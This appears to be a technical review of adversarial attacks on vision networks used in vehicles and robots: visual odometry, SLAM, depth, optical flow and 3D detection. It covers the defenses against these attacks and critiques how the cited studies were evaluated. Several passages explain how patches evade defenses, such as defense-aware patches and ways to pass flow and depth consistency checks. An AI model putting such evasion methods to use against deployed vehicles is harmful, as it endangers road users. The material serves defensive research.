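Bundle adjustment refines many camera poses and 3D points together so that the projected points match their observed positions in all the images. A false turn that fits two frames may therefore be inconsistent with a longer sequence. On KITTI, Wang and colleagues report an average rotation drift of 3.05° per 100 m for TartanVO and 0.30° for ORB-SLAM, a conventional system that optimizes over many frames. But ORB-SLAM had more translation drift and lost track on 9 of 16 difficult simulated routes.

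**Loop closure** detects when the vehicle has returned to a place it visited before and corrects the trajectory so that both visits map to the same location. This can remove a large accumulated error, but it doesn't help a vehicle that never revisits a place, such as a car that crosses a city once.

**Inertial sensors** measure movement without images. At 10 frames per second, the 0.05° bias in the example amounts to 0.5° per second, which a well-calibrated gyroscope should normally reveal. Accelerometers are less helpful against a false translation because their errors grow quickly when a program converts acceleration into distance. Extra sensors don't rule out every attack. *DisorientLiDAR* (2025) reports that its attack on laser-based positioning still caused errors of 0.28 and 0.5 m in a system supported by GPS and inertial sensors.

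Geometric odometry programs commonly reject inconsistent matches. They compute a camera movement from a few randomly chosen matches, count how many others agree, and repeat this many times. They then discard the matches that disagree with the best result. False matches on a patch that fills 22% of the image would usually be a minority, unless the rest of the scene has little texture. TartanVO's pose network instead processes the whole flow field and has no explicit step for discarding part of it.

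The system that Nemcovsky and colleagues attacked had none of these safeguards, only the true length of each movement, and the one that Chawla and colleagues attacked had none at all. Newer odometry often includes at least one. For example, *Leveraging Consistent Spatio-Temporal Correspondence for Robust Visual Odometry* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) combines flow over several frames with bundle adjustment. But researchers are still developing frame-to-frame systems. *PoseFM* (2026) estimates each movement from optical flow and can draw several samples to show how uncertain the estimate is. An attack might increase that uncertainty, which would make it easier to detect, or it might produce a wrong estimate with low uncertainty.

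### A mapping system with safeguards

Simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM) adds a map to odometry. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms*, Gkeka, Sun and colleagues (2025) attacked GCN-SLAM, which uses a neural network to find distinctive points in each frame. The rest of the system comes from ORB-SLAM2 and includes bundle adjustment, loop closure and relocalization, which searches the map for the current position after tracking fails. GCN-SLAM also receives measured depth, but no inertial data.

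The attack computes image noise that would mislead an ordinary image classifier and adds it to the frames, without using the point-finding network. The table gives results for five indoor recordings at ε = 0.10, where the noise is clearly visible.

| Recording | Position error, clean | Position error, attacked | Untracked frames, clean | Untracked frames, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 | 0.21 m | 0.39 m | 0% | 75.8% |
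| Floor | 0.33 m | 0.47 m | 14.0% | 26.8% |
| Desk | 0.02 m | 0.04 m | 0% | 0% |
| Desk 2 | 0.04 m | 0.07 m | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Room | 0.16 m | 0.63 m | 0% | 38.5% |

The safeguards evidently did not prevent large errors. When the system loses track, the vehicle can detect the failure and could stop. A wrong position without a warning is more dangerous, and this also happened. At ε = 0.05, the error in the Room recording rose from 0.16 to 0.52 m even though the system tracked every frame.

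The noise may not have to be adversarial. Gkeka and colleagues report no test with random noise of the same strength, and stronger noise sometimes did less harm. When they altered only the regions around detected objects, the system lost 91.9% of the frames in Desk 2 at ε = 0.005 but none at ε = 0.05. Such differences suggest that results vary from run to run. Wang and colleagues ran ORB-SLAM five times on each route for that reason, but Gkeka and colleagues don't mention repeated runs.

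The system was most sensitive to its depth input. With noise in the depth images, it failed to estimate any poses. Those images came from a depth sensor, so the result doesn't show how a SLAM system would respond to errors from an attacked depth network.

Attackers can also target loop closure itself. *SoK* (2022), a study of sensor spoofing against robotic vehicles, describes changing the surroundings so that two different places look alike. In its experiment, ORB-SLAM2 mistook a T-junction for a stretch of straight road it had seen earlier and moved the vehicle's estimated position there. A false loop closure can thus immediately cause an error that biased odometry would take many frames to build up.

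### Attacks from 2024 to 2026

Several later attacks create false matches between views. *Kaleidoscopic Background Attack* (2025) places a disc with a rotationally symmetric pattern beneath an object. If the disc has six identical segments, a camera that moves 60° around the object sees the same background as before. Optimizing the segments made the attack more effective on several pose networks, both digitally and with physical discs. *PatchPoison* (2026) inserts a small checkerboard into a collection of photographs to corrupt the camera positions computed from them. *PoInit-of-View* (2026) perturbs images to spoil their matches, so the mapping program places far fewer cameras and 3D points. The last two attacks target offline scene reconstruction, not a moving vehicle.

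A moving pattern could be harder to reject. Zhang and Mori's *DAP* uses a patch whose content moves in a fixed direction. The patch caused serious deviations in simulated tests of conventional odometry. Matches on such a patch agree with one another, so a program that looks for the largest consistent group of matches may choose them if the patch supplies enough points.

Some attacks target complete SLAM systems. *Adversary is on the Road*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues, presents a patch designed to go unnoticed, and *Controllable Spoofing Attacks on Visual SLAM in Robotic Vehicles*, by Xu, Deng and colleagues, presents an attack framework. *Adversarial Attacks on Robot Localization Systems via Deep Feature Perturbation* (2026) reports tests on six routes with real robots that found their position by comparing camera frames with 500 stored images. The position error, measured against GPS, was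 larger under attack, but the perturbation was added through the robot's software, not by changing the physical scene.

Researchers have also attacked large networks that estimate camera poses, depth and 3D points from many images at once. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) trains a generator to perturb all views of a scene together to attack one such network, VGGT. *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (2026) points out that VGGT outputs a confidence value for each pixel's geometry but not for the camera pose. A program that uses VGGT would therefore have difficulty filtering out the bad poses.

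No study has yet compared current odometry systems under the same optimized attack. Hefny, Dantu and Ko (2026), in *SLAM Adversarial Lab*, tested seven SLAM systems under fog, rain and camera faults, but these disturbances were not optimized against the systems. Which system performs better can also depend on the type of disturbance. In *Failure or Drift?* (2026), the tracker DPVO had a smaller position error than DROID-SLAM in 30 of 43 tests with simple image changes such as brightness and contrast, but DROID-SLAM did better in all 33 tests with disturbances that account for the scene's geometry.

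## Adversarial training for depth and flow networks

Adversarial training attacks a network while it is still learning and trains it to give the correct output anyway. For an image x with correct output y, it looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(F_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where F_θ is the network and L its error. The inner maximum is the attacker's search for the most damaging change δ, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. Every update of the weights changes which δ does the most damage, so the program has to search again at each step. To save time it usually stops after a few gradient steps, and the network learns to resist only attacks about as good as that search can find.

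### Choosing the correct output

A depth or flow network outputs continuous values rather than a class label, so its estimate always shifts a little when the image changes, and adversarial training can only make the shift smaller. The types of error induced during training also matter, because a network trained only on attacks that make cars look farther away may still be vulnerable to attacks that make them look nearer.

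For depth, y is also hard to obtain. A laser scanner measures only a small share of the pixels, and if a program pastes an attacked car into a street photograph, the laser points there still measure the street behind the car. One substitute is a pseudo-label, the original network's estimate for the unattacked image, which covers every pixel but repeats the network's mistakes. If the network estimates 8 m for a car that is 7 m away, this trains it to estimate 8 m under attack too.

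In *Adversarial Training of Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2023) instead use view reconstruction, the principle by which self-supervised depth models learn. They had designed the printed car patch a year earlier.

### An attacked car in two views

The program treats a photograph of the rear of a car, cut out with its shadow, as a flat board with the car's real width and height. It places the board 5 to 10 m from the camera, turned by up to 30° to either side, and draws it into both images of a KITTI stereo pair. Then it perturbs the car in one image and passes only that image to the depth network.

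The program uses the depth estimated from the attacked image to rebuild that image from the other one, then compares the result with the unattacked original. The adversarial pattern therefore affects the comparison only through the depth estimate.

The two KITTI cameras are 0.54 m apart. With a focal length of 720 px, a car at 7 m shifts by 55.5 px between the images. If the attack doubles the car's estimated distance, the predicted shift is only 27.8 px, and the program fills the car's place with the wrong part of the car or the background. Training reduces this mismatch. It needs no measured depths, but the car's true distance is still built into the image pair because the program drew both views for a chosen distance. When Cheng and colleagues deliberately drew the second view for half the real camera spacing, the car's outline in the depth map became blurred.

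The comparison is weakest on plain surfaces. If the paint 28 px away has the same color, a wrong depth there adds almost no penalty, and the network has to learn the distance from the car's edges and details.

### Limiting the number of altered pixels

Cheng and colleagues give the training attack an L0 bound because the attack has to stand in for printed patches. This bound limits only how many pixels the attack may alter. In the main experiments, the limit is a tenth of the pixels.

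Like the hard edge of a patch, a pixel count gives an optimizer no slope to follow. The program therefore gives each color value two adjustable numbers, one for brightening and one for darkening. For such a number b, the change is b clipped to the range from 0 to 1, and the penalty is

½·(tanh(b/γ) + 1),

where γ is a small scaling constant. The program adds up the penalties over the pixels, using the largest of the three color channels. At b = −3γ the penalty is about 0.002 and the color doesn't change. At b = 3γ it is already 0.998, so increasing the change further costs almost nothing. Most pixels therefore end up either unaltered or strongly altered.

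The attack minimizes the same depth loss as the group's printed patch, and each perturbation must work across several distances, angles and backgrounds. The training uses a different loss from the attack, so the method departs from the strict min-max problem. The attack is optimized only to make the car look farther away, and the paper reports no separate results for attacks that make it look nearer.

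### Errors with and without an attack

Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Monodepth2 and Depth Hints with this method, with training toward pseudo-labels, and with contrastive training, which teaches the encoder to produce similar features for the attacked and unattacked image without using depth. They also repeated all three with projected gradient descent (PGD), which can change every pixel of the car by up to 0.1 of the color range.

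The table gives the results for Monodepth2. The second column gives the average error against measured depth on ordinary KITTI images. The remaining columns give the depth error that a new attack causes on the pasted car.

| Training | No attack | 1/10 of pixels | 1/3 of pixels | PGD, 0.1 | PGD, 0.2 | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.13 m | 6.08 m | 9.99 m | 11.68 m | 17.10 m | 2.71 m |
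| Limited pixel count, reconstruction | 2.16 m | 0.25 m | 0.52 m | 1.53 m | 3.46 m | 0.39 m |
| Limited pixel count, pseudo-labels | 2.16 m | 0.94 m | 2.08 m | 2.53 m | 6.14 m | 1.35 m |
| Limited pixel count, contrastive | 3.22 m | 1.75 m | 2.65 m | 12.74 m | 20.14 m | 6.40 m |
| PGD, reconstruction | 2.17 m | 0.82 m | 4.32 m | 1.38 m | 3.81 m | 0.40 m |
| PGD, pseudo-labels | 2.15 m | 1.18 m | 4.09 m | 1.64 m | 5.04 m | 0.84 m |

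Reconstruction clearly works better than pseudo-labels, though by less than the difference reported in the paper's introduction. The introduction compares an error of 0.25 m for reconstruction with 1.18 m for pseudo-labels, but the pseudo-label network had trained on PGD perturbations. With the same perturbations as the reconstruction network, its error was 0.94 m. Replacing the pseudo-labels with measured depth lowered the error only to 0.75 m, so the original network's mistakes account for little of the gap.

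The paper also states that every hardened network resists every attack better than the original, but in its own results, contrastive training with a limited pixel count made Monodepth2 more vulnerable to PGD and to the patch.

Adversarial training slightly reduces accuracy on ordinary images. Training with reconstruction raised the average error by about 2% on Monodepth2 and 5% on Depth Hints, while pseudo-labels did not raise the error on Depth Hints. Fine-tuning took about 10 hours on one workstation GPU. Training from scratch took about 70 hours and gave better protection, but raised the error on ordinary images to 2.47 m.

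The paper measures each error under attack as the change from the same network's estimate without the attack. It doesn't report how far the hardened network's estimate is from the distance at which the program placed the car, which is the error that would matter for a braking system.

### How strong the new attacks were

Cheng and colleagues optimized new attacks on each hardened network with full access to its weights. A credible test requires at least this, since a perturbation made for the original network would reveal little about the hardened one. But their attack on a limited number of pixels did not find the worst case. The patch in the last column covers a tenth of the car, so an attack that may change a tenth of the pixels could produce the same patch, and an ideal search would do at least as much damage. The pixel attack did more damage than the patch on the original Monodepth2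 (6.08 m against 2.71 m) but less on the hardened one (0.25 m against 0.39 m). Depth Hints shows the same reversal.

Perturbations transferred from the network trained with pseudo-labels caused an error of 0.29 m on the hardened network, slightly more than those optimized directly on the hardened network. Knowing the weights gave the attacker no advantage, which also suggests that the direct search was too weak. An error of 0.39 m is still small, but 0.25 m is not an upper limit for an attacker who can change a tenth of the pixels.

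The PGD results are more reassuring because direct access does help the attacker, and the error grows steadily with the permitted change, as expected if the gradients are still informative. However, the standard setting was only 10 steps, while Wong and colleagues used 500 to steer Monodepth2's predictions.

The network was trained on only one kind of perturbation, so most of the tests used attacks it had not been trained on. The protection carried over well to the patch and to PGD. APGD, a stronger version of PGD, caused an error of 0.93 m at a limit of 0.1, and the paper concludes that attacks of this size cause less than 1 m of error. But ordinary PGD had caused 1.53 m at the same limit, so APGD was the weaker attack here. Two other tests, Gaussian blur and a simulated laser beam, are weak evidence about the defense because they changed the original network's estimates by only 0.3 to 0.5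 m. Training hardly altered the effect of the laser beam (0.51 m before, 0.49 m after).

### Other cars, other surfaces and the road

The 0.25 m error was for a black SUV whose photograph the network had seen in training. Errors were larger for objects it had not seen.

| Object | Original network | Hardened network |
|---|---|---|
| Black SUV (used in training) | 6.08 m | 0.25 m |
| Blue sedan | 4.26 m | 0.65 m |
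| White sedan | 4.26 m | 1.41 m |
| Gray SUV | 6.38 m | 1.57 m |
| Traffic barrier | 4.48 m | 1.62 m |

Adversarial training removed 96% of the error for the familiar car and 64% to 85% for the others. Training on photographs of many vehicles would be an obvious next step.

The extended version, *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks*, tests how much the pasted car contributes. Perturbing the street images directly instead raised the error from an attack on a tenth of the pixels from 0.25 to 0.82 m, so most of the protection doesn't depend on the pasted object. The range of viewing angles mattered even less, since training only on straight views gave an error of 0.27 m. The method also reduced ManyDepth's error from 2.68 to 0.30 m.

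Neither version of the paper tests a texture that covers a whole vehicle. Such a texture can change every visible pixel by any amount, while the strongest attacks in the tests changed either a third of the pixels freely or all of them by up to 0.2. It also works from the side, where a flat picture of a car's rear can't adequately represent the car. The main training method leaves the road and neighboring objects unaltered, so any resistance to road patches and roadside objects would be incidental and still has to be measured. The 2024 extension excludes optical distortions such as a water drop on the lens, so protection against scratched lenses is doubtful.

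For the physical test, Cheng and colleagues again filmed a moving car with their printed patch on its back. The patch produces a hole in the car in the original network's depth maps, but not in the hardened network's. They give no error figures. Both networks processed the same scenes, so the patch was evidently not re-optimized against the hardened one. They argue that attacks are weaker in print than in edited images, so a defense that works against digital attacks should also work on the road. That is reasonable for the same kind of patch on the same kind of car, but it doesn't replace a road test with a patch optimized against the hardened network.

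### Perturbed frames for flow networks

Schrodi and colleagues adversarially trained RAFT, PWC-Net and Robust FlowNetC. They fine-tuned each network for 30,000 steps on 194 image pairs from KITTI 2012, using one pair per step, both with and without an attack. They computed each attack against the network's current weights with untargeted I-FGSM. Separate runs limited the change to any color value to 0.002, 0.005, 0.01 or 0.02.

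All three networks became more robust on KITTI 2015 to new I-FGSM attacks and to MI-FGSM, a variant with momentum that was not used in training. MI-FGSM uses the same gradients and the same perturbation limit, so this is only a modest test of generalization. Training with larger perturbations gave more protection, while training at 0.002 did little against attacks of 0.02.

The protection had a price on unattacked frames. The table shows RAFT's endpoint error.

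| Limit in training | Brightness levels out of 255 | Endpoint error without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | – | 5.47 px |
| 0.002 | 0.5 | 5.96 px |
| 0.005 | 1.3 | 7.13 px |
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 8.96 px |
| 0.02 | 5.1 | 10.15 px |

Schrodi and colleagues describe the negative effect as small, except for Robust FlowNetC, which became significantly worse. For RAFT this is fair only at the smallest limit, where the error rises by 9%, compared with 86% at 0.02. The smallest limit allows a change of only half a brightness level, which is too small to store in an ordinary 8-bit image, so training at that limit protects against an attack that hardly exists outside the computer.

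The attacks may not have caused the whole increase. The networks saw the same 194 pairs about 155 times with no other variation, which makes overfitting more likely. Fine-tuning a copy on the same pairs without attacks would have separated the two effects, but the paper mentions no such control. It also doesn't test the trained networks against patches, for which its main remedy is a larger receptive field. By comparison, Schmalfuss and colleagues found that training with random snow made RAFT more stable in snow without reducing its accuracy, though random snow is much easier to withstand than an optimized perturbation.

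### 3D detectors and depth-aware perturbations

Detectors that predict 3D boxes directly have labeled boxes to train on, so the correct output is not in doubt. The difficulty is that they make several kinds of prediction at once. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *AdvMono3D*, attack these in turn. One gradient step increases the error in the object's 2D position and size, the next the error in its 3D size, position and orientation, and the third the error in its depth. Then the cycle starts again. The depth term is

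(√2/σ)·|estimated depth − true depth| + log σ,

where σ is the detector's own estimate of its uncertainty. For the same depth error, the term is larger when the detector is wrongly confident, so the attack can gain by moving the depth or by shrinking σ.

The training attack changed each color value by at most 3 of 255 levels and took three steps, enough for one full cycle through the three errors. The table shows average precision for cars of moderate difficulty in KITTI, and its last two columns use the cycling attack.

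| Detector | No attack, ordinary training | No attack, adversarial training | Attack, ordinary training | Attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUPNet | 16.4% | 13.6% | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| MonoDLE | 12.3% | 10.1% | 0.9% | 4.8% |
| MonoDDE | 16.3% | 13.4% | 0.7% | 5.2% |
| DID-M3D | 17.1% | 13.2% | 1.4% | 6.0% |
| DART3D (Li and colleagues) | – | 14.9% | – | 8.0% |

Adversarial training reduced the four existing detectors' precision on unattacked images by 17% to 23%, a far larger loss than the depth networks had. One likely reason is that Cheng and colleagues perturbed only a single pasted car in each image, whereas the detectors' training perturbed the whole frame. After training, the attack still removes more than half of each detector's remaining precision. All the tests changed pixels digitally, so they don't show whether the training helps against a printed patch.

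DART3D, the detector that Li and colleagues propose, adds a denoiser that switches on at random half of the time during training. The denoiser learns to turn the attacked image x + δ into x − δ, which goes past the clean image x in the direction that makes detection easier. Under attack, the detector reached 3.9% with neither the denoiser nor the random switch, 4.0% with only the denoiser, 3.9% with only the switch and 8.0% with both. The paper doesn't explain what the switch does without a denoiser, so it is hard to say where the gain comes from.

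The 8.0% result may depend partly on what the attacker knows. In a separate comparison, precision was highest when the attacker was unaware of the denoiser, a setting that Li and colleagues concede is hard to achieve in practice. An attacker who knows about the denoiser could average the gradients with it on and off and optimize one perturbation for both cases. Li and colleagues don't describe such an attack, but one could well push the 8.0% back toward the values of the other detectors.

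## Patch removal and consistency checks as defenses

Unlike adversarial training, which hardens the network itself, patch removal and consistency checks leave the network unchanged, so a developer can add them to an existing system. Patch removal alters the image before the network estimates depth or flow, while a consistency check compares the finished estimate with other evidence.

### How LGS and ILP find and alter a patch

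Optimized patches often contain abrupt color changes, which create large image gradients, or differences between neighboring pixels. Two detect-and-remove defenses, local gradient smoothing (LGS) and inpainting with a Laplacian prior (ILP), search for these gradients. LGS comes from image classification, and ILP is a later variant for programs that recognize actions in video from optical flow.

LGS uses the first derivatives of the image, while ILP uses the second derivatives (the Laplacian), which respond strongly to thin lines and fine texture. Both scale the result from 0 for the weakest gradient in the image to 1 for the strongest, then divide the image into overlapping blocks and mark every block whose combined gradients exceed a threshold. In their tests, Scheurer and colleagues used blocks that were 16 px wide and overlapped by 8 px.

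LGS darkens the pixels in the marked blocks. It multiplies each one by

1 − min(1, 15·g),

where g is the pixel's scaled gradient. A pixel with a gradient of 0.02 loses 30% of its brightness, and any pixel above 0.067 turns black. ILP checks each marked pixel again and keeps only those with a gradient above 0.033. It then fills them in with colors from the edge of the marked area, which looks more natural than black spots.

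Neither method models what a patch looks like. The scaling makes the strongest gradient 1 in every image, even one without a patch, so foliage, fences, license plates and the outlines of cars can all trigger the filter.

### Attacks that include the defense

Earlier tests of LGS and ILP for action recognition used patches optimized without the defense. Scheurer and colleagues also built defense-aware attacks, which optimize the patch with the defense in place.

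Thresholds, clipping and inpainting have no useful gradients, which makes it hard to optimize a patch against defenses that use them. The attack therefore runs the real defense when it computes the flow, but replaces these steps with simple approximations when it computes gradients for the patch. For example, it treats pixels that the defense left alone as if they had passed through unchanged. Pixels that the defense turned black or filled in still provide no gradient, so the loss also penalizes strong image gradients in the patch. This favors smooth patches, which the filter may fail to detect.

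The test used patches 100 px wide on KITTI. The table gives the flow deviation outside the patch. An "ordinary" patch is one optimized without the defense.

| Network | No defense, ordinary patch | LGS, ordinary patch | LGS, defense-aware patch | ILP, ordinary patch | ILP, defense-aware patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 73.74 px | 3.75 px | 23.36 px | 4.66 px | 55.26 px |
| Robust FlowNetC | 1.78 px | 2.97 px | 3.27 px | 3.11 px | 3.25 px |
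| SpyNet | 1.48 px | 3.97 px | 4.05 px | 3.34 px | 3.36 px |
| PWC-Net | 2.17 px | 3.34 px | 4.13 px | 3.29 px | 4.25 px |
| RAFT | 0.33 px | 1.45 px | 1.46 px | 1.43 px | 1.49 px |
| GMA | 0.56 px | 1.31 px | 1.60 px | 0.99 px | 1.51 px |
| FlowFormer | 0.57 px | 1.30 px | 1.67 px | 1.41 px | 1.81 px |

The defenses help only FlowNetC, which patches disrupt far more than they disrupt the other networks. The improvement is large against ordinary patches, but a defense-aware patch undoes most of it for ILP. The other six networks have a larger flow deviation with either defense than without one, even when the attacker doesn't know about the defense.

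The defenses also made all seven networks less accurate on unattacked images. LGS raised SpyNet's endpoint error by 5%, from 24.03 to 25.15 px, but it more than doubled the errors of the accurate networks. RAFT's error rose from 0.63 to 1.42 px with LGS and to 1.36 px with ILP. RAFT's low error without a defense suggests this version was trained on KITTI, which may exaggerate the relative increase. Scheurer and colleagues chose the settings of both defenses to protect FlowNetC, and other settings might have harmed the other networks less.

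### Why the defended networks score worse

The larger deviations can reflect improved flow rather than larger errors. For RAFT, GMA and FlowFormer, the most effective defense-aware patches contained fine noise, although the loss favored smooth ones. With a noisy patch, the defense filters the patch and leaves the rest of the image intact, probably because one very strong gradient in the patch makes all the others weaker after scaling. The flow outside the patch then improves, which increases flow deviation because the metric includes any change in the flow.

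With ILP, RAFT's error against the true flow was 1.36 px on unattacked images but only 0.68 px with the defense-aware patch. Undefended RAFT had an error of 0.80 px with an ordinary patch. The defended network was therefore slightly more accurate than the undefended one under attack, but much less accurate without an attack. The 0.68 px is not a worst case, because Scheurer and colleagues selected the patches for flow deviation rather than for error against the true flow.

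The handmade checkerboard confirmed that the filter was responsible. It changed RAFT's flow by only 0.19 px without a defense, but by 1.45 px with LGS and 1.53 px with ILP.

The results were similar on Spring and on HD1K, which contains real driving images. On two older rendered datasets, Sintel and Driving, the defenses reduced accuracy less and sometimes improved robustness. On one version of Driving, RAFT's deviation was 4.74 px with an ordinary patch and without a defense, but 3.28 px with a defense-aware patch and ILP. Scheurer and colleagues relate the difference between datasets to how often strong gradients occur in each.

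Flow estimation is particularly sensitive to such filtering because it has to match two frames. Strong gradients often mark the corners and fine details that make a match unambiguous. Suppose the corner of a car moves 5 px between frames. If it lies in a marked block in the first frame but not in the second, the defense erases it only from the first, and the network has nothing to match. If the defense alters the corner in both frames, the edges of the altered area can still follow the fixed block grid instead of the car, which adds false motion. An image classifier can often still recognize a car with a few details missing, but a flow network has to estimate the motion of every pixel.

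### Masking and altering images for depth networks

In 2019, Hu and Okatani proposed defending monocular depth networks by masking part of the input image. Masking has the same basic weakness as patch removal, because an attacker can optimize against both the depth network and the program that chooses the mask.

Cheng and colleagues tried five general input transformations against their printed car patch:

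- JPEG compression, at quality levels from 90 down to 20.
- Fewer color levels, with 5 to 2 bits per channel instead of 8. Two bits leave only four brightness levels per channel.
- A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of a window 5 to 25 px wide.
- Random noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.1 of the color range, or about 25 brightness levels.
- Autoencoders, networks that rebuild the image and are meant to drop anything unlike their training data. Cheng and colleagues trained four designs on KITTI images, leaving out the 100 test scenes.

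These methods mainly target faint noise that depends on exact pixel values. A printed patch already has to work despite the blur, noise and color errors that printers and cameras introduce. At the input size Cheng and colleagues used, a patch one-third the width of a car spans about 50 px at a distance of 7 m. A 25-px median filter would remove much of the patch's detail but keep its coarse light and dark areas. It would also erase thin poles and distant lane markings.

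LGS is also poorly suited to removing their patch, because the attack's smoothness term weakens the gradients that LGS detects. Removing a texture that covers the whole vehicle would also remove the vehicle's surface. Attacks that scratch the lens or add another one leave no patch for a detector to find.

### Averaging features over small image shifts

*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, first posted in October 2025, removes nothing from the image. The method shifts the image by every whole number of pixels up to d in each direction, which gives (2d + 1)² versions, or 25 for d = 2. The early part of the network computes features for each version. The method then reverses the shift in each set of features, averages the sets and passes the result to the rest of the network, leaving the weights unchanged.

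The idea is that a perturbation tuned to exact pixel positions has a different effect on the features after each shift, while the scene's own features still line up. If the N effects are equally large and unrelated, averaging reduces their typical size to 1/√N, or 20% for 25 versions. If they have an average correlation of ρ, what remains is

√[(1 + (N − 1)·ρ)/N].

The paper reports correlations of 0.09 to 0.41 across the layers of an image-classification transformer. For 25 versions, the formula then gives a remainder of 36% to 66%, instead of the 20% it gives without correlation. More shifts would help little, because the remainder cannot fall below √ρ, where ρ is the correlation.

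For optical flow, the attack changed every pixel of the first frame by up to 10/256 of the color range. Averaging RAFT's features recovered up to 29.2% of the lost accuracy on DAVIS, a video collection made for object segmentation. DAVIS has no ground-truth flow, so the reference was presumably RAFT's output on the unattacked frames. The method recovered only 7.5% of the lost accuracy under adversarial snow and 3.7% under adversarial rain.

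For stereo depth, the defense reduced the error under attack by 71.9%, from 63.97 to 17.98 px, but about 71% of the pixels were still badly wrong, compared with 85% without the defense. Randomized smoothing, an older method that adds random noise to the input, reduced the error further in this setting, to 11.06 px, but did worse against stronger perturbations.

The gain for monocular depth depends on the error measure. With the smaller of two DINOv2 encoders, the method recovered 68.3% of the loss in squared relative error, which weights large errors heavily, but only 32.5% of the loss in root-mean-square error. With the larger encoder, it recovered 47.3% and 7.0%, respectively.

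The paper reports a defense-aware attack only for image classification, not for flow, stereo or monocular depth. On an adversarially trained classifier, averaging raised accuracy under attack from 46.4% to 55.2%. When the attacker included all the shifts in the optimization, accuracy fell to 52.4%, so about two thirds of the gain remained.

According to the paper, the memory needed for a defense-aware attack is itself a protection, because it rises from 346 MB to 10.6 GB per image. This is a weak barrier, since many graphics cards have more memory than that and an attacker could process the shifts one at a time. The tests on flow, stereo and depth also did not include patches. Attackers usually optimize a patch to work at many positions, so shifting it by 2 px should do little to stop it.

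### Comparing forward and backward flow

A program can compute the flow from the first frame to the second (F) and from the second back to the first (B). If both are correct, following one and then the other leads back to the starting pixel x. The check therefore computes

‖F(x) + B(x + F(x))‖

and rejects pixels where this length is too large. It also rejects some correct estimates, because a surface that disappears behind another object has no match in the second frame.

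Suppose a car moves 10 px to the right behind a patch stuck to the windshield. The correct flow for the patch is zero in both directions, and accurate networks such as RAFT estimate zero there. If a network also extends the zero flow to the car, it estimates the car's forward flow as 0 px instead of 10 px and its backward flow as 0 px instead of −10 px. The two estimates still sum to zero, so the car passes the consistency check with an error of 10 px.

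The check would work better against chaotic false motion. If the forward flow is wrongly 40 px and the backward flow at the destination point is −10 px, the 30 px mismatch is easy to detect. To pass, an attacker has to make the false forward and backward flows cancel. Zero flow in both directions is the simplest way to do this, and the attacker only has to add the swapped pair of frames to the loss. Scheurer and colleagues tested patch removal but not this check.

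### Comparing depth with the road and over time

A program can compare a car's estimated depth with the distance given by the flat-road formula. With the camera from the earlier example, a car at 7 m touches the road 170 px below the horizon. If a patch makes the depth network estimate 15 m, the two values differ by about a factor of two. To hide this mismatch, an attacker would also have to falsify the contact point, for example with a fake lower edge or shadow.

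This check is useful mainly at short range. If the car pitches up or down by 1° and the program doesn't correct for it, the horizon is off by about 13 px. The road formula then gives 6.5 to 7.6 m for a car at 7 m, but 28 to 69 m for a car at 40 m. An added lens can pass the check at any range because it shifts both values together. Checking the depth of the road itself would not reliably expose a road patch either, since the AdvRM attack is designed to keep the road's estimated depth unchanged. Cheng and colleagues tested only image transformations as defenses, so their results don't show how well their patch would work against a road check.

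Changes over time provide further evidence. If a car drives 5 m toward a parked vehicle, from 20 m away to 15 m, the vehicle's image grows by a factor of 20/15 ≈ 1.33.

- An attack that multiplies the depth by 1.3 gives 26 m and then 19.5 m. The ratio is correct, but the distance seems to shrink by 6.5 m although the car drove only 5 m.
- An attack that adds 6 m gives 26 m and then 21 m. The distance shrinks by the correct 5 m, but the ratio is 1.24 instead of 1.33.

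A check that uses both wheel speed and image growth would therefore catch either attack. The two measurements give the distance without a depth network, since 5 m/(1.33 − 1) is about 15 m. To evade the check, an attacker would also have to corrupt the measured image growth by attacking optical flow or the object detector.

The method requires a stationary object, because the speed of a moving one is unknown. It also fails when the distance hardly changes, as when one car follows another at the same speed. Cheng and colleagues drove behind their patched car in roughly this way and calculated detection rates from single frames, so their road test doesn't show what a check over time would add.

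### A second camera or another sensor

Stereo depth seems a good check on monocular depth because it relies on geometry instead of learned scene cues. It computes distance from disparity, the shift of a point between the left and right images. With KITTI's cameras, this shift is about 56 px for a point 7 m away.

Repeating patterns can produce false matches here too. If a pattern repeats every 20 px, a disparity of 36 or 16 px fits almost as well as 56 px. Those false matches would put the surface at about 11 or 24 m. But in *DepthVanish*, Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that simple repetition is not enough in a small patch. The network RAFT-Stereo estimated 7.1 m for such a patch at a true distance of 7 m. Adding regular gaps between the repeated tiles in both directions raised the estimate to 14.1 m.

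The full attack optimizes a small tile, repeated across the patch, to bring disparity to zero, which corresponds to infinite distance. One loss term pushes the tile's values toward 0 or 1, and another favors smooth areas. Together they create clear gaps within the tile, so the attacker doesn't have to choose the gap width by hand.

In edited KITTI images, the patch measured 0.89 × 1.26 m and stood 5 m from the camera. The attack counted as successful on a pixel only if the estimated disparity was wrong and below a set fraction of the true value. It succeeded on 55% of the pixels for PSMNet, 92% for STTR and 97% for DeepPruner. Patterns from two earlier whole-image attacks, used as patches, succeeded on only 2% to 8% of the pixels for these and two other networks. STTR's average disparity error was 69 px, and the correct disparity at 5 m is about 78 px. If all the errors lowered the disparity,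 the average estimate would be about 9 px, which corresponds to a distance of more than 40 m.

Xing and colleagues also printed the patch, mounted it on a white board and photographed it with a phone from two positions 30 cm apart. The stereo networks generally placed the patch too far away, but the effect was weaker than in edited images. They attribute this to changing light and the imprecise positions of the phone. To avoid the positioning problem, the researchers ran a separate test with an Intel RealSense D435i, a commercial stereo depth camera. Patches optimized on each of five networks disturbed its depth map, even when the researchers turned the patch. The paper shows these physical results only as images, without error figures, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

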